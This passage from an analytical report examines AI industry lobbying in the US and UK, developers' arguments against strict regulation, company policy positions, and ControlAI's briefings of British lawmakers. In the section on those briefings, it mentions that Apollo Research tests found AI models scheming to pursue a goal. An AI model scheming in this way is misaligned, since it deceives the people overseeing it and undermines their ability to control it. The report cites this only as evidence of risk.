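| Energy, health care, critical infrastructure and the federal budget | 4 | AI in health care |
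| Children's safety | 2 | KIDS Act |
| Possibly frontier AI rules | 4 | "Artificial Intelligence Oversight" |

The last row counts more than oversight. It also includes a bill on national security safeguards, a line that combines AI reliability with cybersecurity and infrastructure, and a line on "Legislation, Regulations and Standards", which could cover an audit requirement, preemption of state laws or a rule about labelling AI images.

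The law requires only one total for the quarter, so the amount Anthropic spent on frontier rules could be close to nothing or most of the $1.97 million. An even split over the 25 lines would put about $315,000 toward those four, but there is no reason to think Anthropic divided its money evenly. Counting lines across the whole filing wouldn't help either, because Anthropic repeated the same 25 under both computers and science.

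Readers also can't tell which side Anthropic took. For many bills, it wrote only that it had lobbied on "provisions related to Artificial Intelligence". It listed the House, the Senate, the White House and two departments, but no members of Congress, officials or dates, because the law doesn't require them.

News reports give a better idea of what concerned the lobbyists. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic, and its models went offline while the company rushed to negotiate, according to Axios. Anthropic would have had to lobby hard that month even if nobody in Congress had proposed a rule for frontier AI. For the previous quarter, Anthropic (2026) reported spending $1,560,000 on lobbying in only three issue areas. The issues it listed included the Defense Department's policy on acceptable uses of AI, which the company and the department had disputed publicly.

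Other filers reveal less. On an *LD-2 Disclosure Form* (2026), OpenAI described its lobbying on computer issues in the last quarter of 2025 only as "Artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright". Some of its later hiring had little to do with rules for frontier AI. Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Lobbying Hires Show Industry’s All-Out Influence Approach* (2026) linked its hires from Meta, TikTok and Google to fights over data centres and energy.

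Long lists can also mislead. A *Lobbying Report* (2026) on the security of advanced AI research, filed in April from Annandale, Virginia, still includes the Artificial Intelligence Advancement Act of 2023. That bill expired in January 2025, when the 118th Congress ended without passing it. A researcher who counted mentions would wrongly record this as active lobbying on the bill.

Another problem with adding the companies together is that they don't all want the same thing. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* reports that OpenAI and Google supported a 2025 provision that would have effectively barred states from regulating AI, while Anthropic opposed it. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". "Most"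 would be well supported, but "all" can't be right if Anthropic's money was on the other side of that year's biggest federal fight over AI.

### Ministers' meetings in Britain

British departments publish the names of the outside organisations their ministers meet, with a short note of the subject. Using these disclosures, lgonza and a co-author counted at least 530 meetings about AI across the government from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which leads on AI policy, held 314 of them, or about five a week.

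By one count, industry voices outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1 at the technology department. Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind had 37 meetings there, roughly one every twelve days, while all non-industry voices had 28. ControlAI had about one meeting with a minister anywhere in government, and none at the technology department.

The article's two authors had a reason to find a large imbalance in access, because it makes ControlAI's record look more impressive. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff founded. ControlAI had the chance to comment on the draft, and the article concludes that ControlAI deserves more funding. The authors disclose all this, and they counted meetings from official records, so anyone can check the count. The results depend mainly on which meetings they classed as being about AI and whom they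 classed as part of the industry. For example, a meeting with Google about a new data centre could reasonably be included or left out.

A rough check suggests that the imbalance would remain if the meetings were counted differently. If the ratio is based on the 28 non-industry voices, industry had about 244 meetings, for a total of 272. That leaves 42 of the 314 meetings unassigned. Even if all 42 had been with campaigners, academics or unions, industry would still have led by about 3.5 to 1. A recount by people with no stake in the answer would be better evidence, especially if it separated risk advocates from everyone else outside the industry.

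The comparison with ControlAI is weaker than it looks, because ControlAI concentrates on backbench MPs and peers. Ministerial records leave out nearly all of its more than 160 meetings, so the ratio of 530 to 1 measures contact with ministers' offices, not with Parliament. Developers may have met just as many backbenchers, but nobody can check because MPs don't have to publish their meetings.

Britain's lobbying register covers only consultants who lobby ministers or the most senior civil servants for paying clients. Twelve AI organisations had such consultants during the period, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon each used three firms. But a company's own employees can lobby without registering, and large developers have in-house teams that do this. The count also leaves out informal conversations and meetings with special advisers, the political aides who often have the most influence on a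 minister's decision.

### Does more access mean more influence?

Ministers have good reasons to see developers often. The technology department wants investment in data centres, and the AI Security Institute needs developers' cooperation. An official drafting a duty to report incidents needs to know which incidents companies already record. lgonza and the co-author accept that meeting companies is part of a minister's job and doesn't show undue influence by itself. Industry also has more separate business to discuss. More than 50 organisations on the industry side had documented access to ministers, and companies with different investment plans need more of a minister's time than a few charities raising the same concern.

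Michael Beckel of Issue One, a critic of the industry, told Fortune (2026) that heavy spending in Washington is one way for companies to "try to buy access and influence". Research supports the claim about access better than the claim about influence. Kalla and Broockman found that donors got to meet more senior people, but Baumgartner and colleagues found that resources explained little about who won.

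Tanglis and O'Grady go further than Beckel and write that the surge in lobbyists "has effectively throttled federal regulation of AI". Their data show only that lobbying grew while Congress did little. Proposed regulation could also have caused the growth in lobbying. By October 2026 members of Congress had introduced at least 99 bills related to AI, about half of them meant to reduce harms, according to a count that POGO cites from the American Action Forum, a think tank. Companies facing that many bills will hire lobbyists even if none of the bills would have passed anyway.

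Some meetings also matter more than others, which a count doesn't show. The department probably learned less from its 37th meeting with Google than from its first, and a minister who has heard only from industry could learn a great deal from one good meeting with a critic. The imbalance may therefore do less damage than the 8.7 to 1 ratio suggests, provided the critic gets a meeting before the decision is made.

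Frequent access probably matters most for that proviso. A company that sees ministers and officials every couple of weeks will often hear about a proposal while it is still a paragraph in an internal note. If the company objects then, the paragraph may never reach the public consultation, where campaigners first learn what the government has in mind. This kind of agenda control would not show up in American or British records, so asking whether ministers hear a serious opposing case before they settle on a policy seems more useful than calling for equal numbers of meetings.

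### What better records would show

Several governments already collect details that US federal and British lobbying records leave out. Wisconsin makes organisations estimate how much of their lobbying effort went on each main bill or topic. Colorado makes lobbyists state whether their client supports a bill, opposes it, wants to amend it or is only watching it. Under similar rules, Anthropic would have had to break down the $1.97 million it spent on lobbying in one quarter and state its position on each bill. Congress could also add AI to the official list of issue areas, with at least one subcategory for rules on the development of advanced models. Without one, lobbying on those rules would be grouped with lobbying on chips and copyright.

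Another gap in the American rules is that the federal definition of a lobbyist generally leaves out anyone who spends less than 20% of their working time for a client on lobbying. A chief executive can therefore meet ten senators in two days without being listed as a lobbyist. A rule that covered any paid representative who meets a member of Congress about a bill would close this gap, and a public diary of members' meetings would be a simpler way to close it.

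In 2021 Britain's Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the prime minister on ethics, proposed that departments publish records of their meetings monthly, in one searchable database and with proper descriptions of the subject. It also wanted the records to include meetings with special advisers and with senior officials below the top rank. Ireland's lobbying register goes further. It covers companies' own staff as well as consultants, includes contacts with ordinary members of parliament, and requires lobbyists to state what result they were seeking.

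These reforms have drawbacks, especially for small groups. Google can assign a compliance team to a new form, whereas ControlAI would have to take the hours from about three people. An employee who wants to warn an MP privately about a safety problem might stay silent if the meeting had to be listed publicly, so any such rule needs an exception for whistleblowers. Companies could also comply without revealing much. A developer might truthfully declare that it supports a bill while its lobbyists work to remove its audit requirement. Colorado's category for amendments deals with part of this problem, but only if filers have to name the amendment they want.

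## What do AI developers tell lawmakers?

Lobbying registers rarely record what anyone said, so the best evidence of developers' arguments in the United States comes from congressional hearings and written comments to federal agencies. Companies are probably more careful in both than in private meetings.

### Six Senate hearings

In 2023 and 2024, a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held six hearings on the "Oversight of AI". Leach analysed the 15 hours of testimony in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026). Leach sorted the witnesses by affiliation, then coded what people said in passages of about three lines and grouped these into themes. Leach was looking for beliefs about AI that witnesses and senators shared, especially ones that suit the industry.

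Witnesses repeatedly made three claims. The first was that AI would bring enormous benefits. The second was that nobody could stop it, or as William Dally of Nvidia put it, "The AI genie is already out of the bottle". The third was that American AI companies were defending national values in a contest with China, and that heavy regulation would put that defense at risk.

Leach also found that senators repeated claims but left out the qualifications. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the first hearing that his company hoped to build tools that could one day help with climate change and curing cancer, but added, "Our current systems aren't yet capable of doing these things." At the second hearing, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer and helping to stop climate change among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that caveat.

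The Blumenthal example is good, but others are weaker. Leach also cites Senator Dick Durbin, but Durbin kept the qualification, since he spoke of AI's "potential" and of what drug companies "could" do with it. Senator Cory Booker used the genie metaphor at the first hearing, and Dally didn't testify until the third, so Booker can't have picked it up from that testimony. Senators may have arrived with these ideas already. Leach doesn't compare their remarks with anything that could show this, such as the same senators' earlier speeches or hearings on another new technology. Blumenthal's belief that AI is inevitable also didn't make him oppose regulation. He doubted that a pause would happen, but in the same remark he complained of a gold rush with no rules.

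Leach overstates the case in writing that witnesses "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry". Leach counts 21 witnesses in one place but writes elsewhere that industry supplied ten of sixteen. The appendix lists 21 and labels eight of them simply as tech industry. The total reaches ten only with Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, two professors whom Leach tags as both academic and industry. Bengio is an odd choice because he had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful systems. Even ten would be 48% of the 21 witnesses, not the 63% implied by ten of sixteen. Only Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Brad Smith of Microsoft spoke for companies building frontier AI, and the witnesses at the last hearing were critics and former insiders.

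Leach openly criticizes the industry and regards most of the promised benefits as hype. A reader who expects AI to deliver much of what Altman described could read the same transcripts and conclude that the senators had simply understood him.

### Do companies bury regulators in evidence?

Federal agencies usually have to consider the written comments they receive before they finish a rule. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner has argued that well-resourced companies can gain control of this process by submitting so much technical material that no one else can match it, which she calls information capture. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of it in AI policy. They collected 2,664 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information from ten agencies, leaving out mass mailings and anything under two pages. They used a language model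 to extract the citations, and it found between 81% and 90% of those in a set of comments they had labelled by hand.

The table compares comments of equal length. The figures in the last column come from applying the study's ratios to its estimate that a business comment of typical length has about four citations.

| Who commented | Citations relative to business | Citations in a typical-length comment |
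|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 0.62 | 2.5 |
| Businesses | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.67 | 6.7 |
| Government bodies | 2.15 | 8.6 |
| Civil society organisations | 2.32 | 9.3 |
| Universities | 2.40 | 9.6 |

Companies cited less in their comments than every group except private individuals, and what they did cite was mostly websites. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often. Companies also wrote only 709 of the comments, so they did not overwhelm regulators with either evidence or the number of comments. Tran and colleagues point out that citing so little is at odds with the industry's own calls for evidence-based policy.

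The result is harder to interpret because trade associations often speak for the same companies. They cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses, so companies may leave the legal arguments to them. Only 38 commenters, including charities and universities as well as companies, made 55% of the citations in which an organisation cited its own work.

The study covers one channel and doesn't measure what regulators did with the comments. Its "business" category includes any company that commented, not just developers. More importantly, a comment can be informative without citing anything. A developer that describes its own unpublished tests gives the agency information that no university could, but the study would count no source. Earlier research on rulemaking by Susan Webb Yackee and others found that business comments have a disproportionate influence on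 final rules. If that holds for AI, the influence probably comes from something other than the sources the comments cite.

### The main arguments against strict rules

In early 2025 the White House asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan. It received more than 8,700 submissions, according to TechTarget. Just Security compared those from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others, and found that they converged on energy, export controls and preemption of state laws. These companies' submissions and later policy papers contain most of the arguments that developers still use.

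Developers usually begin with the benefits that regulation could delay. OpenAI (2025) told the White House that more than 400 million people were using ChatGPT, that the cost of a given level of AI ability was falling about tenfold a year, and that "layers of laws and bureaucracy" could keep people from the gains. Some economic research supports this worry. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) cites an estimate that regulatory restrictions slowed economic growth by about 0.8% a year between 1980 and 2012, but the estimate covers regulation in general, so it is weak evidence of what a rule for a handful of companies would do. The paper also cites a figure of up to $35,000 a year for a company's costs of complying with the EU's AI Act, excluding certification, while Anthropic spent 56 times that amount on federal lobbying in a single quarter.

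The best reply is that a delay loses only the benefits the public would have had during that time, and may be worth it. Suppose a new model is worth $2 billion a month to the public, and an outside audit holds it back for one month. The audit is worth the delay if it lowers the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster by more than 0.2 percentage points. Nobody can measure that change in risk well, which is why people who agree about the benefits of AI still disagree about audits. A more optimistic reply is that regulation can encourage innovation. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) credits Europe's data protection law with spurring better privacy technology. That is some evidence that companies adapt to rules, but not that the rules made them more productive overall.

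Developers mention China almost as often. OpenAI told the White House that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. It said the Chinese developer DeepSeek had shown that America's lead was narrow, and that state laws would be easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones. Fortune (2025) remarked on the submission's "frequent invocations of China". *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has since argued that delaying a release "even by a month" could make the United States lose its lead.

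This argument is strong against some rules and weak against others. If America's lead really is only a few months, a licence that takes half a year to obtain could erase it, and American law would have little hold over the Chinese developers who took over. Publishing a safety framework or reporting an incident would take hardly any of the engineers' time. Rivalry with China also has more than one policy implication. Anthropic suggests a treaty with China, modelled on the Cold War nuclear arms talks, to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. In another submission, from October 2025, OpenAI (2025) used the need to keep America's lead to argue for more energy and infrastructure. A lawmaker who hears about China should ask how many weeks of delay the proposed rule would cause.

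Developers also argue on behalf of smaller companies. Altman asked senators in 2023 for a law that wouldn't stop innovation by small companies, open-source developers and researchers. A fixed cost does weigh more on a small company, but the compute and revenue thresholds in targeted regulation are meant to deal with this problem. The argument is stronger for models whose weights (the numbers that make them work) anyone can download. Their developer can't monitor every user or recall the model, so a law requiring either could amount to a ban on releasing models this way.

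Developers also object to the patchwork of state laws. OpenAI counted "781 and counting" AI-related state bills by March 2025, and Google asked the government to "preempt a chaotic patchwork of state-level rules on frontier AI development". *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides*, a commentary published by Bloomberg Government, argues that fragmented rules could hand leadership to China. Fifty definitions of a dangerous incident would certainly be expensive and make nobody safer. But the 781 were bills, not laws, they covered every kind of AI, and most state bills never pass. A developer can also often apply the strictest state's rule everywhere.

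OpenAI's proposed remedy is harder to defend than its complaint. It offered the federal government a "purely voluntary" partnership and asked in return for preemption of state rules on the security of frontier models. The proposal would have removed those rules without putting a single binding federal standard in their place.

Some opponents of new rules say that existing law is enough. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, argued in 2024 that lawmakers should depart from "the existing regulatory regime" only once they understand AI's marginal risks, meaning the risks it adds to those of ordinary computer systems. Casper and colleagues quote him among several prominent people who made this argument. IBM's Christina Montgomery made a related case to the Senate, asking for rules on particular uses of AI rather than on "the technology itself". Laws against fraud, negligence and discrimination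 already apply to people who use AI, and courts, unlike statutes, can consider the facts of each case.

Existing law works less well for catastrophic risk. A company can't pay for a trillion dollars of damage, so the threat of a lawsuit deters it too little. OpenAI also undermined the argument that lawsuits make regulation unnecessary when it asked for "liability protections" in its 2025 submission.

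Regulating only the uses of AI could even make it less safe, according to a mathematical model in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025). In the model, a developer builds a general-purpose system and a specialist company adapts it for a particular market. If the regulator sets a weak safety standard for the specialist alone, the final product can end up less safe than with no regulation, presumably because the developer leaves the safety work to the specialist. Suitable standards for both companies can improve both safety and performance in the model. Nobody has shown that the model describes the AI industry, but it gives a reason to doubt that regulating only uses is the cautious choice.

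The last common argument is that lawmakers should wait for more evidence. When California was considering a bill on frontier AI in 2024, Amodei wrote that the immature science of testing AI "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Casper and colleagues disagree with the call to wait, but they cite a study that supports his point. It found that many tests meant to show whether a model is harmless mostly reflected how capable it was, so a law requiring those tests would have made companies measure mainly capability.

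Casper and colleagues reply that a good record can mislead when the danger is a rare disaster. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine times before it exploded in 1986, and the successful flights helped engineers disregard warnings. Evidence of catastrophic risk from AI might likewise appear only when a catastrophe happens. Amodei's objection is to prescriptive rules, so it does not rule out the disclosure laws that Casper and colleagues want.

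### Safety work as a reason not to regulate

Developers can also point to their existing safety work. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) argue that this work can help companies avoid binding rules, whatever else it achieves. They build on the legal scholar Tim Wu, who noted in 2003 that companies can reduce the burden of a law by designing around it or by getting it changed. Wu's main example of designing around the law was file-sharing software built to escape copyright. He had lobbying in mind as the way to change the law, and Yew and Judge add safety techniques as another.

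Their best example is evaluations, the tests that developers run to see whether a model has dangerous abilities. Companies present these tests as rigorous in their own safety frameworks. Anthropic says they give "strong evidence" of what a model can do, and OpenAI calls its tests "science-backed". But both companies have described the science to governments as "nascent". If lawmakers accept both descriptions, they will trust the companies to test their own models and will put off binding rules until the science matures. Companies also fund much of the research meant to develop that science.

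Yew and Judge find something similar in two other areas. Google asked the EU to exempt open-source software from its AI Act, arguing that such software was critical to innovation, and the final law partially exempts it. Some developers also use one AI system to supervise another and emphasise how little human input this needs. Yew and Judge worry that this will make it harder to say who is responsible when something goes wrong.

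They don't claim that any of these techniques fail, or that companies adopted them in bad faith. Both descriptions of evaluations could be honest, because a test may be good enough for a company to delay a product but still too crude to write into law. Recent events only partly fit their account, which suggests that developers will steer lawmakers towards voluntary standards. By late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both supporting compulsory outside audits.

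### Where the companies stand

Pielemeier and colleagues compared the main policy statements of five companies. All but Microsoft's, which dates from 2023, are recent.

| Company | Should government be able to stop a release? | Outside audits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, through a new agency, if a model poses a significant catastrophic risk | Yes, with measures such as random assignment to keep assessors independent |
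| OpenAI | Doesn't say, but wants a stronger federal testing body | Yes, as a requirement in every state law |
| Google | No general power to block, but developers would certify their own models to an industry-funded body that government supervises | Yes, every year, at first mainly on whether a company followed its own process |
| Microsoft | Yes, through licences for models and for the data centres that train them | Only as part of licensing |
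| Meta | No, but companies would share partly trained models and staff with government | Not mentioned |

Developers that call for regulation are therefore asking for very different things. The agency Anthropic proposes could keep a finished product off the market, while Google's scheme relies heavily on what developers say about themselves. Andreessen Horowitz doesn't belong in a table of developers because it invests in AI companies, but Casado's position is closest to Meta's.

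Developers also differ on state laws. Anthropic opposes federal preemption of state laws unless Congress passes a law at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposal. OpenAI now talks of "reverse federalism", in which state laws lead up to a national standard and the federal government handles national security and highly technical reviews. Google appears to defer to the federal government on national security without taking an explicit position on preemption.

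Several of these positions have changed. In March 2025 OpenAI wanted a voluntary scheme and relief from state rules on frontier models. It now wants state laws to require audits, published safety frameworks and incident reports. In 2024 Anthropic warned against premature rules, but it has since proposed an agency that could block Anthropic's own releases. Better models and worse incidents may have changed executives' minds. But developers also had more to gain from influencing the rules than from resisting all of them once California passed its law in 2025.

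### Public support and private objections

A developer can praise regulation in public and work against it in private, but outsiders rarely get to see this. Vipra and Korinek (2023) describe one of the better documented cases, from 2023, in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*. The chief executives of Google and OpenAI had publicly asked for more regulation, while Google and Microsoft had pressed the EU to put duties on the companies that adapt general-purpose models and not on those that build them. Google is the only company in both groups, and its positions were consistent only in the narrow sense that it favoured rules that mostly applied to other companies.

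More often, companies support regulation in general but oppose particular bills. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says that large parts of the industry fought California's 2024 bill "with all their might", even though the bill covered only the largest companies and a narrow class of models. Much of that opposition was public, so this wasn't deception. A company can want regulation and sincerely think a particular bill is bad, but its support becomes harder to believe if it objects to every serious bill.

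ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that several technology executives called for regulation at about the same time in September 2026, but they didn't agree on what Congress should pass. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reported that OpenAI was the most supportive of talks then under way in the Senate Commerce Committee. Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups were sceptical and feared that the talks would let the industry police itself.

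### Do developers want rules that hurt their rivals?

Critics suspect that companies ask to be regulated because, as Stigler pointed out, rules can keep out competitors. Vipra and Korinek note that Google's chief executive held up Europe's data protection law as a model for AI, and that some analysts think this law helped big technology companies because smaller ones found it harder to comply. OpenAI's researchers had suggested restrictions on large amounts of computing power, which would also have been easier for established companies to comply with. Dickinson thinks AI is especially prone to this kind of regulatory capture because it changes quickly and a few companies hold most of the resources and information. Revell (2026), in *Top AI companies call for safety measures*, reported that critics answered the September 2026 warnings from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft with concerns about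 innovation, competition and China.

The charge is much more convincing for licences than for audits. Suppose an audit costs $5 million a year. That adds 0.5% to the costs of a developer that spends $1 billion on training. A new rival at the frontier would need roughly the same billion, so the cost of training would be a far bigger obstacle than the audit. A start-up with a $20 million budget wouldn't be covered. A licence could keep rivals out, because a regulator could delay or refuse it while the established companies carry on selling models they already have. Microsoft's 2023 proposal to license data centres also suits its own business of renting them out.

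Developers can reply that some of their proposals would burden them considerably. A government power to block dangerous releases would first affect the company with the most capable model, which is often Anthropic. Randomly assigning assessors would stop Anthropic from choosing a friendly one. Anthropic also wants developers to report stolen model weights within 15 days, and both it and OpenAI support legal protection for whistleblowers across the industry. These proposals are difficult to see as attempts to keep out small competitors.

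Strict rules could still be good for business for the developers that propose them. A developer that already spends heavily on safety loses less from a strict rule than a rival that doesn't, and it may win customers who want safer products. It could therefore propose the same policy out of sincere concern or commercial interest, and reading the proposal won't show which motive it had. Lawmakers could learn more from how the developer responds to a bill that would hurt it more than its competitors.

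A company can also ask for regulation in order to face less of it. If it expects strict state laws, it gains from a mild federal law that replaces them, even if the federal law applies equally to every developer. OpenAI's 2025 submission fits this description better than the claim that large developers want regulation to crush small rivals. Critics who look only for barriers to entry could miss this strategy.

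A rule that protects the big developers from competition might still be worth having. Vipra and Korinek note that intense competition can push companies to release models too soon and skimp on safety research, and that a few developers are easier to monitor than many. But they add that companies with little competition earn higher profits and could spend them on building more powerful and possibly more dangerous models faster.

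## How do lawmakers receive people who warn of extreme risk?

Risk advocates get far fewer meetings than developers, but they report that the meetings usually go well. ControlAI, which has published the most about such meetings, has briefed well over a hundred British parliamentarians since late 2024. Nearly half of those who hadn't already signed its statement later signed it. It is harder to tell whether the briefings changed anyone's mind.

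### Inside a ControlAI briefing

Leticia García Martínez leads ControlAI's work with British parliamentarians. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) describes her meetings up to mid-May 2025. Just over a third of the lawmakers she met were MPs, about as many were peers, and the rest sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament, so she emailed lawmakers she didn't know, kept emailing when they didn't answer, and offered a 45-minute briefing.

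She estimates that 80 to 85% of them were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using a chatbot for tasks such as drafting a speech. Their staff knew slightly more. An MP typically has three to five staff, many of whom spend their time on constituents' problems, and some peers have none. Several lawmakers and aides told her that technology firms often lobbied them about AI's benefits, and that they found it refreshing to hear about the risks. She doesn't say exactly how many told her this, but it fits the records of ministers' meetings.

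García Martínez opens by handing an MP the one-sentence statement from 2023 that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority. If she made the claim about extinction herself, the MP would expect her to prove it. She also hands over the list of signatories and points out the scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. She then explains that they are worried because developers train AI systems on data, instead of writing them line by line like ordinary software, and understand little of what results. Dario Amodei has guessed that researchers understand maybe 3% of how the systems work. To show that loss of control is more than a theory, she describes tests by Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, in which models schemed to pursue a goal.

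She argues that AI developers should have to show that their systems are safe, just as engineers have to show that a bridge can carry several times its expected load and drug companies have to test a medicine before they sell it. Lawmakers usually follow this easily. But engineers know how to calculate the load on a bridge, while nobody has an agreed way to prove that a general-purpose AI system is safe. Applying the same standard to AI could therefore amount to a ban, which an MP who liked the bridge example may not have realized.

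The meeting ends with two requests: to sign the campaign statement, and to suggest a colleague who might be interested.

### How many lawmakers signed?

By May 2025, one in three of the lawmakers García Martínez had met had signed a statement containing the word "extinction", although staffers and MPs who saw the draft had told ControlAI that nobody would put their name to that word.

García Martínez's second account, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, covers meetings up to February 2026. By then she had given 140 first briefings, 126 of them to parliamentarians in person and 14 to staff alone. MPs made up 42% of the sample, peers 35% and members of devolved legislatures 22%. A background in computing, or experience with problems that need international cooperation, such as climate change, mattered more to how lawmakers reacted than their party did, although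 she had expected the parties to react differently.

The number of signatories reached 125 on 5 May 2026, according to lgonza and a co-author. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the two Houses, so about 46 were MPs, or 7% of the Commons. The conversion rate, counting only people who hadn't signed before they met ControlAI, had risen to 48.5%. The total has hardly changed since. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) put it at more than 125 in late July, and ControlAI's home page, *Superintelligent AI*, gives the same figure.

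García Martínez writes that growth became "non-linear" once 40 or 50 lawmakers had signed, because supporters introduced their colleagues and newcomers felt safer. The totals partly support this. In the first six months, one in three of 70 lawmakers signed, which is about 23 signatures, or four a month. The Guardian's *Scores of UK Parliamentarians Join Call to Regulate Most Powerful AI Systems* (2025) reported that the total had passed 100 by early December 2025, so the rate had risen to about eleven a month. Over the next five months it fell to about five. ControlAI may have run out of easily persuaded lawmakers, or it may have put less effort into the statement once it began asking for a ban on superintelligence.

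The conversion rate also doesn't explain many of the 125 signatures. ControlAI held a little over 160 meetings. Even if each was a first meeting with someone who hadn't signed, a rate of 48.5% would yield only about 78 signatures. The other 47 or so people must have signed without a meeting or before one began. lgonza and the co-author attribute only five to ten of these signatures to constituents' emails. Most of the remaining signatories probably heard about the campaign from colleagues or were already worried about AI.

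### What do the signatures prove?

All the figures on the meetings come from ControlAI or people close to it, and no outsider has interviewed the lawmakers. García Martínez acknowledges that parliamentarians are polite and won't tell a visitor that she has wasted their time, so she counts signatures, introductions and offers to host events instead of compliments. This is sensible, but it doesn't account for who agreed to meet her.

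The 48.5% can't be applied to the rest of Parliament, because lawmakers who accept a briefing on the dangers of AI are probably more worried about AI than those who ignore the email. At first García Martínez also looked for lawmakers with an interest in AI, though she later found that writing to everyone worked better than she had expected. ControlAI doesn't say how many people it approached, so nobody can work out how unusual the lawmakers who accepted were.

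The briefings could have produced the signatures without changing any opinions, as Hall and Deardorff's theory would predict. Few peers would sign a statement on superintelligence unless asked. ControlAI could test how much it persuades lawmakers by picking half of a list of them at random to approach first, then comparing what both halves say about AI in Parliament six months later. Camp and colleagues ran experiments of this kind with professional lobbyists and found no significant effect.

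Lawmakers also risk little by signing, because a signature doesn't commit them to a bill. Peers never face re-election, and many of the best-known signatories are former ministers who no longer have to make the policy work, such as Viscount Camrose, who was once responsible for AI. Supporters also want different things. Luciana Berger, a Labour peer who leads the campaign in the Lords, told Ahmed that success would mean both recognising superintelligent AI as a security threat and "serious and significant investment" in Britain's own AI. Some risk advocates would regard a new national competitor as part of the problem.

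ControlAI has since made a much stronger demand. In September 2026 more than 70 MPs and peers signed a letter urging the prime minister to support Sobel's ban on superintelligence. Stan reports that they included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. If they had all signed the earlier statement too, three-quarters of its Westminster supporters had accepted the new demand. This is the best evidence that their concern is more than politeness, though signing a letter is weaker evidence than a vote would be.

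### Is the campaign unusually successful?

lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and judged it one of the fastest in recent political history. Their ties to ControlAI are a conflict of interest here too, and much of their information came from its staff, but they published enough figures for readers to check the conclusion.

Two of the eight campaigns sought pledges from voters or local councillors. The table shows the other six, with monthly averages calculated from the published totals.

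| Campaign | Parliamentarians | Time | Average per month | What supporters did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask (climate law) | 412 | 3.5 years | 9.8 | Signed a parliamentary motion |
| ControlAI | 125 | 16 months | 7.8 | Signed a statement |
| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | 87 | 12 months | 7.3 | Backed a referendum |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature) | 246 | 5.5 years | 3.7 | Backed a bill |
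| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | about 50 | 3 years | 1.4 | Signed open letters |
| Results UK (a charity) | 375+ | 40 years | 0.8 | Joined all-party groups |
| Conservative Environment Network | 130+ at peak | 15 years | 0.7 | Joined a network |

ControlAI compares well on this measure, but its total includes peers and 32 members of devolved legislatures. If only MPs count, its average falls to about 2.9 supporters a month. That equals Zero Hour's average and is well below the 7.3 of the People's Pledge, whose supporters were all MPs. Monthly averages also make newer campaigns look stronger, because the keenest supporters sign first.

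The paper says that ControlAI had fewer resources than any comparable campaign, but its own figures contradict this. Zero Hour had one or two people working on Parliament, compared with about three at ControlAI, and the Net Zero Scrutiny Group had no staff at all. The paper also rates ControlAI's request as demanding and the Big Ask's parliamentary motion as slightly less so, but a reader could reasonably reverse that order, since the motion supported a particular law.

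ControlAI campaigned on an unfamiliar subject. Hardly any MPs had heard of superintelligence when it began, whereas Zero Hour began after Parliament had declared a climate emergency, and 61% of the public already wanted an EU referendum when the People's Pledge started. ControlAI deserves credit for bringing superintelligence to MPs' attention. But a climate bill was in the government's programme 18 months after the Big Ask launched, while ControlAI's first 16 months led to only two Lords debates and an amendment.

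### Congress since 2023

American officials were also willing to listen. In *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, Orpheus and hath discuss 50 to 70 meetings that Orpheus held with congressional staff in May and June 2023, while working with the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the extinction statement. Most aides had no firm view on extinction risk and some were already worried, though Orpheus had expected them to dismiss it as science fiction. They were mainly junior or mid-level staff with many other priorities, and they were grateful to anyone who would explain what a large language model was.

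Few offices planned to act on the warnings. About one in ten was considering introducing a bill or helping with another. Orpheus counted about four aides who cared a lot about extinction risk and were well placed to move legislation. Many offices asked for a draft bill, but Orpheus didn't have one.

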